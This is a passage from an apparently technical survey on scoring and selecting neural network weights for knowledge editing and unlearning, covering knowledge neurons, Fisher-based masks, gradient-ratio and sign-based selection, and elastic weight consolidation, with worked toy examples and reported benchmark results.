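Simple models reveal differences between these scores that are hard to see in large ones. In the one-weight model p = sigmoid(w), let w be 10. The probability of "yes" is then 0.99995, and deleting the weight lowers it to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at w = 10, with a gradient of 0.000045, so gradient times weight predicts a loss of only about 0.0005. This is called saturation. Using the second derivative barely helps. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that the loss on "yes" will rise by 0.0023, when it actually rises by 0.69, and the diagonal Fisher gives the same poor estimate. Integrated gradients recovers the right answer because its path passes through the steep part of the curve:

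10 ∫₀¹ sigmoid′(10α) dα = sigmoid(10) − sigmoid(0) ≈ 0.5

Saturation is common in transformer attention, where one token may already receive nearly all of the weight. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important attention activations for this reason. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

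They also found that attribution patching can miss an activation whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but estimating the indirect effect as −1 would make the estimated total zero. To catch such cases, they block the gradient through each layer in turn and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

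Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to the curvature of the network after the patched activation. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which has almost no correlation with this later curvature. Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term for the whole network and divide its size by that of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

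The warning score for the weight at w = 10 is 5, which correctly signals a problem. But adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss only from 0.0005 to 0.0027, far below the true value of 0.5. Splitting the deletion into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.45. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 percent.

### Rescaled layers

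Rescaling layers can change the diagonal Fisher without changing the outputs, but some other scores stay the same. Suppose the logit for "yes" is w₁w₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The table shows what happens when we multiply w₁ by 10 and divide w₂ by 10.

| | w₁ before | w₁ after | w₂ before | w₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the logit | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
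| Diagonal Fisher | 0.42 | 0.0042 | 0.105 | 10.5 |
| Gradient times weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Multiplying w₁ by a divides its diagonal Fisher by a², so by that measure w₁ goes from four times as sensitive as w₂ to 2,500 times less sensitive. The scores from gradient times weight, Optimal Brain Damage, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero don't change, because the weight grows as fast as its gradient shrinks.

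Sundararajan and colleagues require that attributions to inputs be identical for any two networks that compute the same function. No score for single weights can fully meet such a requirement, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a hidden layer and undo it downstream without affecting the outputs. This is possible between the value and output matrices of an attention block because there is no nonlinear function between them. If the transformation mixes several activations, the gradient-times-weight scores keep the same total over each matrix but are distributed differently among the weights.

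### Components that back each other up

Suppose a model has two components, x and y, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when deleted. If either one is enough to produce the answer, the output is F = x + y − xy. If the model needs both, the output is F = xy. The table gives the credit that x receives when both are present.

| Way of scoring x | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value | 0 | 1 |
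| Delete x alone | 0 | 1 |
| Delete both, then restore x | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, moving x alone | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, moving both | ½ | ½ |

When either component is enough on its own, deleting x has no effect because y compensates, and an editor might wrongly conclude that x contributes nothing. The gradient is also zero, so the diagonal Fisher can't detect the component. Causal tracing resembles the third row, since it restores one activation in a disrupted run. It finds backups easily but can miss components that only work together. Moving both components along the path of integrated gradients gives credit in both cases but does not distinguish between them. The interaction between x and y does distinguish them, and it appears in the off-diagonal second derivatives, which Optimal Brain Damage drops and Hassibi and Stork keep.

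There is some evidence of backup in real models. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites findings of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning different sets of neurons that encode the same fact. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on 200 questions. Switching off any one of five neurons left accuracy at 54.5 percent, while switching off all five lowered it to 52.5 percent, or four fewer correct answers. This is weak evidence of backup because the difference is small and each neuron might have had an effect too small to change an answer by itself.

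### Knowledge neurons

The idea that a fact might sit in a handful of neurons owes much to Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a model that fills in masked words, in a version with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", their score for neuron i is

Attr(kᵢ) = kᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αkᵢ)/∂kᵢ dα

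where P(αkᵢ) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation. They approximated the integral with 20 steps. (On the saturated sigmoid, the same 20-step rule gives 0.44 rather than 0.5.) The search for a fact's neurons then goes as follows:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt, at the position of the masked word.
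3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20 percent of the highest score.
4. Keep only neurons that pass for more than 70 percent of the prompts. Raise or lower this threshold by 5 points at a time until a relation has between 2 and 5 neurons per fact on average.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar, on the assumption that different phrasings of a fact share only the neurons that express the fact. Dai and colleagues ran the search on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "capital of". For comparison, they also scored neurons by activation alone and applied the same filters.

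| | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

They also tried editing facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each knowledge neuron's column of the down-projection and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they changed the same number of random neurons. To try to erase everything the model knew about people's birthplaces, they set the columns of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 107 percent on birthplaces and by 1 percent on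 other relations.

Some of these results are less informative than they look. The average of 4.13 neurons is weak evidence of how widely BERT spreads a fact, because the search adjusts its threshold until the number is between 2 and 5. The suppression test is also close to circular, because it selects neurons whose suppression should lower the answer's probability and then checks that suppressing them lowers it. As written, the formula changes one neuron and holds the others in its layer fixed, so the integral equals the probability that the model loses when that neuron is set to zero. (The search took only 13.3 seconds per fact, so the software probably scaled many neurons at once, in which case the score would match that loss less closely.) The better evidence is that facts with different relations share almost no neurons, and that the neurons responded more strongly to web sentences containing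 both the subject and the answer than to other text about the subject.

### Grammar passes the same test

Niu and colleagues object that the procedure works just as well for grammar as for facts. They ran it on BERT with phrases such as "this student" and "these students" and found one neuron for singular and another for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pair containing "these" or "those". Setting it to zero made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used them. Grammar and facts looked similar on every measure of localization they tried, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

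Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2 percent of the model's grammatical predictions. When other researchers edited facts through knowledge neurons, the success rate ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent, depending on the model and data set. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can modify a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of which words go together, and that calling this knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

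They make a similar argument about ROME. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still described Rome as the capital of Italy when the prompt began with "Rome". After another edit changed its answer for whom to see about a toothache to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

The grammar result is strong evidence against treating a successful search as proof that a fact is stored in the neurons it returns. It is weaker evidence that facts are stored elsewhere, since the same neurons could take part in both grammar and factual recall. Suppressing the plural neuron may also have overturned few predictions because other components back it up, even if it does encode number. Whether an association has to work in both directions to count as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined.

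### Locating neurons since then

Later work has tested the assumption that different phrasings of a fact share neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) counted how many of the neurons found for a fact recur in at least two of its paraphrases. On Llama-3-8B, three different locating methods all found no consistent set for 77 percent of facts. Even for facts that counted as consistent under Dai and colleagues' method, only about 16 percent of the neurons recurred across paraphrases. The original search hides this variation because it discards neurons that don't recur.

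Chen and colleagues tested erasure on inconsistent facts, for which attribution finds different neurons depending on the phrasing. Erasing the neurons found for one phrasing hardly carried over to other phrasings, scoring 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings raised this to 0.40 but increased perplexity on ordinary text by 105 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use.

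*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues that knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small direct the flow of information without storing it. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 unrelated facts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas Dai and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT. The increase is also odd because deleting a single neuron with a high positive integrated gradient should lower that probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons could explain the result, as could a ranking that ignored the sign of the gradient scores. The study tested only 20 prompts on one layer of one small model, so it doesn't settle how larger models store facts.

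Other researchers have changed the score itself. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) multiplies a neuron's activation by the amount its column of the down-projection adds directly to the answer's logit. This resembles activation times gradient but ignores the effect of later layers. On GPT-J, the same update succeeded for 99.8 percent of edits when applied to the neurons found this way and for 66.6 percent when applied to Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons. This is evidence about which neurons are easier to edit, not about where the fact is stored. *Parameter-Aware Contrastive Knowledge Editing* (Zhai, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead sums plain gradients along paths through the feed-forward blocks. Because the gradients keep their signs, they can cancel along a path even when every weight on it affects the answer.

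Scores from many prompts also have to be combined. A neuron that scores 10 on one prompt and 0 on nine others has a higher average than a neuron that scores 0.9 on all ten, though the second is more dependable. *RACE* (2026) therefore ranks neurons by a conservative lower bound on their average score instead of the average itself.

A neuron set that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a small set of neurons that earlier work had linked to made-up answers. The neurons predicted the behaviour, and intervening on them affected it, but the method did not pick out a unique set. The paper recommends checking how far the selected neurons overlap across tasks, data sets and training objectives before claiming to have located anything. Dai and colleagues' procedure is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026)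 applies it to find neurons associated with knowledge of social bias, then strengthens those neurons to make the model less biased.

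## Picking the weights to change

After scoring every weight, an editor still needs a rule for choosing which ones to change. The simplest is to change the weights that the target depends on most, which in practice means those with the highest Fisher information on the target's data.

### The highest Fisher values

The rule comes from fine-tuning, where people wanted to teach a model a new task by training only a small share of its weights. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) introduced FISH Mask, which estimates the diagonal Fisher once, before training, from a small sample of the new task's examples. It then trains the k weights with the largest values and freezes the rest. If the task needs a new output layer, the method computes the Fisher values while that layer's weights are still random and always trains the new layer.

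In *FISH-Tuning*, Xue, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the same mask to small add-on modules such as LoRA, which leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. They compared masked and unmasked modules with equal numbers of trainable weights, using BERT on language-understanding tasks. The mask raised LoRA's average score from 70.4 to 72.3 in one comparison, and raised the score of an adapter module from 67.9 to 73.3 in another. It lowered the scores of a third design, UniPELT. The masked modules chose their weights from five layers, while most of the unmasked ones used only one to four, so part of the gain may come from spreading the weights over more layers.

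These experiments measure only how well the model learns the new task, so they don't show whether high-Fisher weights are a good choice when an edit must also leave the model's other behavior unchanged.

### A matrix for each fact

Most locate-then-edit methods choose a layer once and write every fact there. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, choose again for each fact. Their method, FiDAL, scores whole matrices in the feed-forward blocks:

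1. Freeze the model. Give each matrix W, with m rows and n columns, a vector a with m entries and a vector b with n entries, both starting at random values. Replace every weight Wⱼₖ with Wⱼₖ(1 + aⱼbₖ).
2. Train only the vectors on the fact, for 60 steps of gradient descent.
3. Estimate the Fisher information of each vector entry and combine the estimates into one score per matrix.
4. Select the one or two matrices with the highest scores, and make the edit there with an existing editor.

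The table of products aⱼbₖ is an outer product. It lets m + n trainable numbers adjust all m × n weights, which keeps the search small. Each adjustment is a percentage of the weight, so the derivative with respect to aⱼbₖ is the weight times its gradient. Rescaling the layers doesn't change this value.

Xu and colleagues added FiDAL to three editors: MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once; UnKE, which retrains a whole layer; and AlphaEdit. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of false facts, with one matrix selected per fact.

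| Editor | Edit success | Works for other names of the subject | Reasoning from the new fact | Other valid answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| MEMIT + FiDAL | 98.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 52.8 |
| UnKE | 99.4 | 76.8 | 35.3 | 48.6 |
| UnKE + FiDAL | 99.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 75.2 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit + FiDAL | 99.2 | 81.4 | 38.8 | 63.4 |

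The last column covers relations with several right answers, where an edit should replace one answer and keep the others. Selecting more matrices helped the edit carry over to other names but damaged more of the answers it should have kept. With UnKE, going from one matrix to five raised the score for other names from 82.1 to 83.5 and lowered the score for kept answers from 61.1 to 56.1.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a better fixed layer than the editors' defaults would do as well as FiDAL. They ran UnKE at different fixed layers, and all of them did worse. They did not try a random matrix for each fact, or the matrix with the lowest score. The results therefore support choosing a place for each fact separately, but they don't show that the benefit comes from using Fisher information to choose it.

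It's also doubtful that the score measures Fisher information as the paper defines it. The main text gives the formula as minus the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss. That loss is already a negative log-probability, so the minus sign makes the result negative wherever the loss curves upward. The appendix uses squared gradients instead, which is the empirical Fisher. To get from the vectors to the matrix, it divides the gradient for aⱼ by a single bₖ, as though aⱼ affected only one weight. In fact aⱼ scales a whole row:

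∂L/∂aⱼ = Σₖ bₖ ∂L/∂(aⱼbₖ)

The appendix then drops the remaining coefficients and a cross term because the results were similar without them, which leaves

score(W) = Σⱼ [F(aⱼ) + (1/n) Σₖ F(bₖ)]

The text calls this an average, but it is a sum over the m rows, so the part from b is multiplied by m/n. That factor is 4 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, and 1/4 for one with four times as many columns as rows. The first and second matrices of a feed-forward block have opposite shapes, so the formula could favour one kind over the other.

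The score may still be a usable estimate. If the entries of b are random with mean zero, the squared gradient for aⱼ is on average proportional to the sum of the squared gradients along row j, which is roughly what the method needs. However, 60 training steps make b less random. It is also unclear from the paper's notation whether those steps train on the old answer or the new one, and this choice can change the rankings substantially.

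### A shared weight

Even a perfect estimate of the target's Fisher information can lead to a bad choice of weights. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1. An editor wants to raise the logit of the target input, (2, 1), from 0 to 1. The model should keep its current answer on a second input, (2, 0), whose logit is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
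|---|---|---|
| Fisher information on the target | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fisher information on the retained input | 0.786 | 0 |
| Change that raises the target's logit by 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retained logit after that change | 2 | 1 |
| KL divergence on the retained input | 0.083 | 0 |

The rule picks weight 1 because the target is four times as sensitive to it. But the output for the retained input also depends on weight 1, so the edit raises the probability of "yes" on that input from 0.73 to 0.88. Editing weight 2 instead would require a change twice as large but wouldn't damage the retained input.

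Large models probably have many weights like weight 1. If a neuron is strongly active on almost any text, its down-projection weights will tend to have high Fisher values on almost any target, so the highest-Fisher rule tends to select them.

### Effect per unit of harm

The example suggests comparing a weight's effect on the target with its effect on the reference set, and a short calculation shows how. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the target's logit rises with weight i, and Fᵢ the weight's diagonal Fisher value on the reference set. An edit has to raise the logit by t, so its changes must satisfy Σ gᵢuᵢ = t, and it should keep the harm ½ Σ Fᵢuᵢ² as small as possible. The solution is

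uᵢ = t · (gᵢ/Fᵢ) / Σⱼ (gⱼ²/Fⱼ)

and the harm it causes is

t² / (2 Σⱼ gⱼ²/Fⱼ)

If only k weights may change, the sums include only those weights, so changing the k weights with the largest gᵢ²/Fᵢ does the least harm. In the example, this ratio is 4/0.786 ≈ 5.1 for weight 1 and infinite for weight 2. Methods that use such ratios usually add a small constant to the denominator. The argument assumes small changes and ignores interactions between weights, but it gives a standard for judging other scores.

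Picozzi derives the same solution for changes to activations, with a full Fisher matrix G instead of a diagonal, and uses the corresponding ratio as an attribution score. For a change Δh and an objective with gradient q, the score is the squared linear effect per unit of Fisher cost:

(qᵀΔh)² / (½ ΔhᵀGΔh)

Doubling the change multiplies both parts of the ratio by four, so the ratio depends only on the change's direction. Picozzi tested it on Pythia-410M by switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Over 303 interventions, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the total probability change that fell on the selected token, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. Attribution patching predicted the raw size of the effect better, as expected, because the ratio divides size out. The experiment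 supports the ratio as a measure of how selective a change is, but it changed activations rather than weights, so it did not test how well the ratio works for picking weights.

### Ratios in unlearning

Most methods that compare a target with a reference set come from unlearning, where people call the target's data the forget set. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) uses two diagonal Fisher estimates, one for the forget set and one for the data to keep. It selects weight i if

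F_forget,ᵢ > α · F_keep,ᵢ

and multiplies each selected weight by

βᵢ = min(λ · F_keep,ᵢ / F_forget,ᵢ, 1)

The user sets α, which controls how many weights qualify, and λ, which controls how strongly they shrink. The more specialized a weight is to the forget set, the closer it moves to zero. The method needs no further training. Rescaling a layer changes both of a weight's Fisher values by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which weights qualify.

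In the two-weight example, the Fisher ratios are 1.27 and infinity. With α = 10, the method leaves weight 1 unchanged and sets weight 2 to zero, which raises the target's logit from 0 to 1 without affecting the retained input. This is the edit we wanted only because weight 2 was negative. If it had been +1, the same step would have lowered the target's logit. Dampening can therefore disrupt an answer, but it cannot steer the model toward a particular new one.

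In tests on image classifiers, disruption was enough to remove most of the accuracy on a chosen class. For one class in the CIFAR-20 data set, the method reduced accuracy from 82.3 to 1.8 percent, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 82.6 to 83.2 percent. Retraining the classifier without that class gave 0 percent accuracy on it and 82.1 percent on the others.

For language models, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, use plain gradients instead of Fisher values:

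scoreᵢ = |G_forget,ᵢ| / (|G_keep,ᵢ| + ε)

Here ε is the 5th percentile of the gradients in the denominator. An ordinary unlearning method then trains the highest-scoring weights. The version called GRIN first adds a small amount of random noise to these weights, because a trained model's gradients are small, which slows unlearning.

In one of their tests, they removed hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks from Zephyr-7B, a chat model. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Successful unlearning should lower accuracy on these questions to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU stays high.

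| Weights trained | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 58.5% |
| All | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Highest gradient on the forget set | 27.4% | 56.5% |
| Highest gradient ratio | 28.0% | 57.0% |
| All, after adding noise | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| Highest gradient ratio, after adding noise (GRIN) | 26.0% | 57.7% |

Without noise, training only the weights selected by the ratio gave almost the same results as training all of them. Combining this selection with noise did best, though by small margins.

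The ratio had a larger effect on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, where the model had to forget a tenth of the authors by learning to decline questions about them. When all weights were trained, the model's answers contained the right key terms for 2.7 percent of questions about the forgotten authors and 87.0 percent of questions about the others. When only the weights selected by the ratio were trained, the figures were 1.6 and 93.3 percent. However, the score on general world facts fell from 88.1 to 85.6 percent. The comparison data consisted of the remaining fictional authors, so the method had no direct information about which weights mattered for general facts.

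In theory, the denominator can be small even for an important weight, because it uses the gradient of the total loss over the data to keep, and gradients from different examples can cancel. A Fisher value doesn't have this problem. The selection in these experiments was also fairly loose, because Anjarlekar and Pombra tried training 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the weights and kept whichever share worked best.

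### Comparing directions

Ratios of gradient sizes ignore the gradients' signs. If raising a weight increases the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the data to keep, the same change helps both unlearning and preservation.

MemFlex, the method in *To Forget or Not?* (2024), applies this idea to regions of the model. It updates a region only if the gradients for forgetting and retaining differ enough in direction and the forgetting gradient is large enough, with a threshold for each condition. The size condition excludes regions that barely affect the target, which matters because a gradient close to zero can point in any direction.

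Kim and Han (2025), in *GRAIL*, compared MemFlex with other methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. The model had to forget some private and copyrighted material and retain similar material that it was allowed to know. The best ordinary method raised the loss on the material to forget and lowered it on the material to retain. With this method, the model forgot 97.3 percent of the private items it was meant to forget but kept only 59.6 percent of those it was meant to retain. With MemFlex, it forgot 94.4 percent and kept 72.8 percent. On copyrighted text, it forgot 98.2 percent and kept 89.0 percent with MemFlex, against 99.8 and 77.7 percent with the ordinary method. MemFlex therefore led the model to forget slightly less and retain considerably more, but these results do not measure where MemFlex places its changes.

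For a single weight, direction is only a plus or minus sign. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, build a mask from the signs alone. Let gᵤ be a weight's gradient for the unlearning loss, which falls as the model forgets, and gᵣ its gradient for the loss on the reference set. An unlearning step changes the weight by −ηgᵤ, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the reference loss then changes by

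−η · gᵤ · gᵣ

This is negative if the two gradients have the same sign, so MUDMAN allows the step only in that case. It repeats the comparison at every training step, using a running average of gᵣ so that the sign doesn't depend on a single batch.

This rule protects the model's confidence in the right answer, whereas the KL divergence measures any change in the output distribution. Suppose the right answer to the retained input in the two-weight example is "yes". Raising weight 1 makes the model more confident in that answer, so MUDMAN would allow it, although the output distribution moves by 0.083. Changing weight 2 is harmless, but a strict reading of the rule blocks it because the weight's gradient on the retained input is exactly zero and has no sign to match. Exact zeros should be rare in a large model, but the sign of a near-zero gradient may be mostly noise, in which case MUDMAN can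 block a harmless update or allow one that does slight damage.

The mask nevertheless worked well. Sondej and colleagues tested whether unlearning would survive an attacker who retrains the model on the forgotten material, so they calculated unlearning gradients on a copy of the model already retrained this way. They also scaled the gradients so that unlearning didn't slow down. In one test, they made the model unlearn molecular biology texts, retrained it on them, and measured its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They accepted only runs in which MMLU accuracy, excluding biology and health, fell by at most one percentage point. They report that MUDMAN beat TAR, the previous best method, by 40 percent, and that most of the improvement came from the sign mask.

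They also compared the sign rule with other selection rules. Adding up the absolute values of the reference gradients, which prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling, worked less well. This counts against the objection to cancelling gradients, at least for masks that are updated during training. One reason may be that absolute values also penalize changes that would help the reference set. They also tried updating only a chosen percentage of weights, those that harmed the target most and the reference set least. The best percentage was around 50, which is also about the share of weights whose signs agree.

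Results for behaviour were less clear. When Sondej and colleagues tried to remove a tendency towards cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse, the mask helped somewhat, but the retrained copy did not. The choice of unlearning loss mattered more than either. The researchers consider the attempt a partial success and suggest that such tendencies may be shallower than the skills and knowledge in their other tests.

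They also found that down-projections, which most knowledge editing methods change, were among the worst places for unlearning. Changing them damaged general performance too much for the amount of forgetting achieved. The best targets were the matrices that feed a block's nonlinear function. They argue that only these matrices can switch a neuron off, and that once it is off, neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive a gradient, so retraining can't easily bring it back. Writing a new answer doesn't require switching neurons off, so the best matrix for removing knowledge may be a poor one for replacing it.

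### Scores that favour shared weights

WAGLE, from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, starts from a more elaborate question. Suppose someone changes one weight by a small percentage and then readjusts the weights to minimize the loss on the reference set. How much does the forget loss, which unlearning tries to reduce, end up changing? After several approximations, the answer is proportional to

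Sᵢ = wᵢ · g_forget,ᵢ − (1/γ) · g_keep,ᵢ · g_forget,ᵢ

where the two gradients are those of the forget loss and the reference loss, and γ stands for the curvature of the reference loss, treated as equal for all weights. The first term is gradient times weight on the target. The second adjusts for the reference set. WAGLE trains the weights for which Sᵢ is largest in size, whatever its sign.

An exact readjustment would give every weight a score of zero. If someone multiplies a weight by 1.01, the readjustment can divide it by 1.01 again, which restores the minimum of the reference loss and returns the forget loss to its original value. The published score differs from zero only because of how the derivation approximates the readjustment.

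The choice of γ also affects which weights WAGLE ranks highest. Jia and colleagues use γ = 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and for hazardous knowledge. At that value, the second term is larger than the first whenever the reference gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight. The ranking then depends mainly on the product of the two gradients, so weights that matter to both sets of data rank highest. In the two-weight example, weight 1 scores over a million times higher than weight 2. To remove toxic behaviour, they use γ = 10⁶, which makes the second term negligible in most cases. WAGLE then chooses the weights the target depends on most, measured by gradient times weight, and the reference set hardly affects the choice.

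It nevertheless improved results in both settings. The table shows Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions after training with two common unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the reference set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers.

| Method | Weights trained | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
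|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference | All | 34.4% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE's selection | 31.3% | 55.3% |
| NPO | All | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| NPO | WAGLE's selection | 29.7% | 50.3% |

To edit behaviour, Jia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse inappropriate prompts. An automatic toxicity score on a standard set of prompts fell from 0.071 to 0.066 when they trained all the weights, and to 0.054 when they trained only the weights WAGLE selected.

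The gains on hazardous knowledge may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Anjarlekar and Pombra trained all the weights of the same model with NPO, MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, compared with more than 20 here. Their forget set covered only cybersecurity, so the results aren't directly comparable. But in their experiment, training only the weights WAGLE selected gave slightly lower MMLU accuracy and slightly better forgetting than training all of them.

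Training shared weights might help because training can adjust some of them to repair damage caused by changes to others. In these methods, the mask determines only which weights can change, and the training loss, which includes the reference set, determines how they change. A one-step edit such as ROME's has no later training to repair the damage. Such repair may explain why a mask that looks dangerous in the two-weight example can still work in unlearning.

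Other researchers treat shared weights in the opposite way and also report gains. Kim and Han freeze weights whose gradients rank in the top 10 percent of their layer for both forgetting and retaining. On private information, this kept 85.3 percent of what the model was supposed to retain, compared with 72.8 percent for MemFlex, though it forgot slightly less. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) goes further in WAGLE's direction. It scores attention heads and parts of feed-forward blocks by the gradient on the forget set plus half the diagonal Fisher on the data to keep, then updates the highest scorers. A high Fisher value therefore makes a module more likely to be changed, whereas a method designed to protect retained knowledge would make it less likely.

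Their formula is based on how much the loss on the remaining data would rise if a module were switched off. That is a sensible way to decide which modules a model can do without, but their method freezes low-scoring modules, which keep working as before. Freezing a module that the model needs for the remaining data wouldn't raise the loss on those data, so the calculation doesn't justify updating that module.

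### The flattest weights

In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) propose what looks like the reverse of the highest-Fisher rule. They recommend updating the weights with the lowest curvature, meaning the smallest diagonal entries in the Hessian of the training loss. (The abstract has this backwards and refers to the largest entries, but the method and the reported results both favour the smallest.)

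Their clearest argument starts from a known one-step unlearning update:

u = −H⁻¹ ∇L_forget

Here H is the Hessian of the original training loss. Multiplying by its inverse makes steps larger where the curvature is low, so the flattest weights change the most, and updating only those weights approximates the full calculation. They also argue that changing flat weights protects better against an attacker who retrains the model. They reason that a weight can't lie in a wide minimum of both the original loss and the forget loss, so unlearning has to move the weights that lie in a wide minimum of the original loss. This is more an intuition than a proof, and their experiments don't include such an attack.

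Both recommendations follow from the harm-minimizing ratio, gᵢ²/Fᵢ, when either its numerator or its denominator is the same for every weight. If all weights are equally important to the reference set, the best ones to change have the largest squared gradients on the target, which is how the highest-Fisher rule ranks them. The best ones have the lowest Fisher information on the reference set if all weights affect the target equally, and for a well-fitted model this is close to having the lowest curvature. The two rules measure sensitivity on different data, so they conflict when the same weights matter to both the target and the reference set, as weight 1 does.

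In the two-weight example, the flattest-weight rule correctly picks weight 2. If the target makes up one in twenty training examples and the rest resemble the retained input, the average curvature is about 0.80 for weight 1 and 0.01 for weight 2. But if we added a third weight whose input is always zero, its curvature would be zero, and the rule would pick it first even though changing it would do nothing. Curvature alone can't be used to distinguish a weight that is used only for the target from one that is never used. Large networks can contain weights that are almost never used, such as those attached to neurons that are rarely active.

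The evidence for the flattest-weight rule comes from updating whole layers of small image classifiers, and none of the tests used a language model. Malekmohammadi and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, then corrected for those labels by updating one layer at a time. Updating the layer with the lowest average curvature gave the largest improvement, but a random guess would have picked that layer a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 of 50,000 labels changed at random, updating the layer they chose gave 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for updating the last layer and 84.0 percent for fine-tuning the whole network on the clean data.

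Flat weights are also risky when an editor divides the gradient by the curvature, because a smaller curvature gives a larger step. In the earlier one-weight model at w = 5, an unlearning gradient of only 0.07 would produce a step of more than 10, enough to reverse the answer.

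## Penalizing changes to weights that other abilities need

A mask either lets a weight change or freezes it. An editor can instead let every weight change but penalize each change, with a larger penalty for weights that other abilities depend on. An important weight can then still change if changing other weights instead would be worse.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to lose the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Once the network has learned task A, they record its weights, wᴬ, and each weight's diagonal Fisher value Fᵢ on A's data. While the network learns task B, they minimize

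L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

The second term pulls each weight i back toward its old value like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ. Apart from the factor λ, which sets how much the old task counts, this term is the diagonal estimate of the KL divergence on task A.

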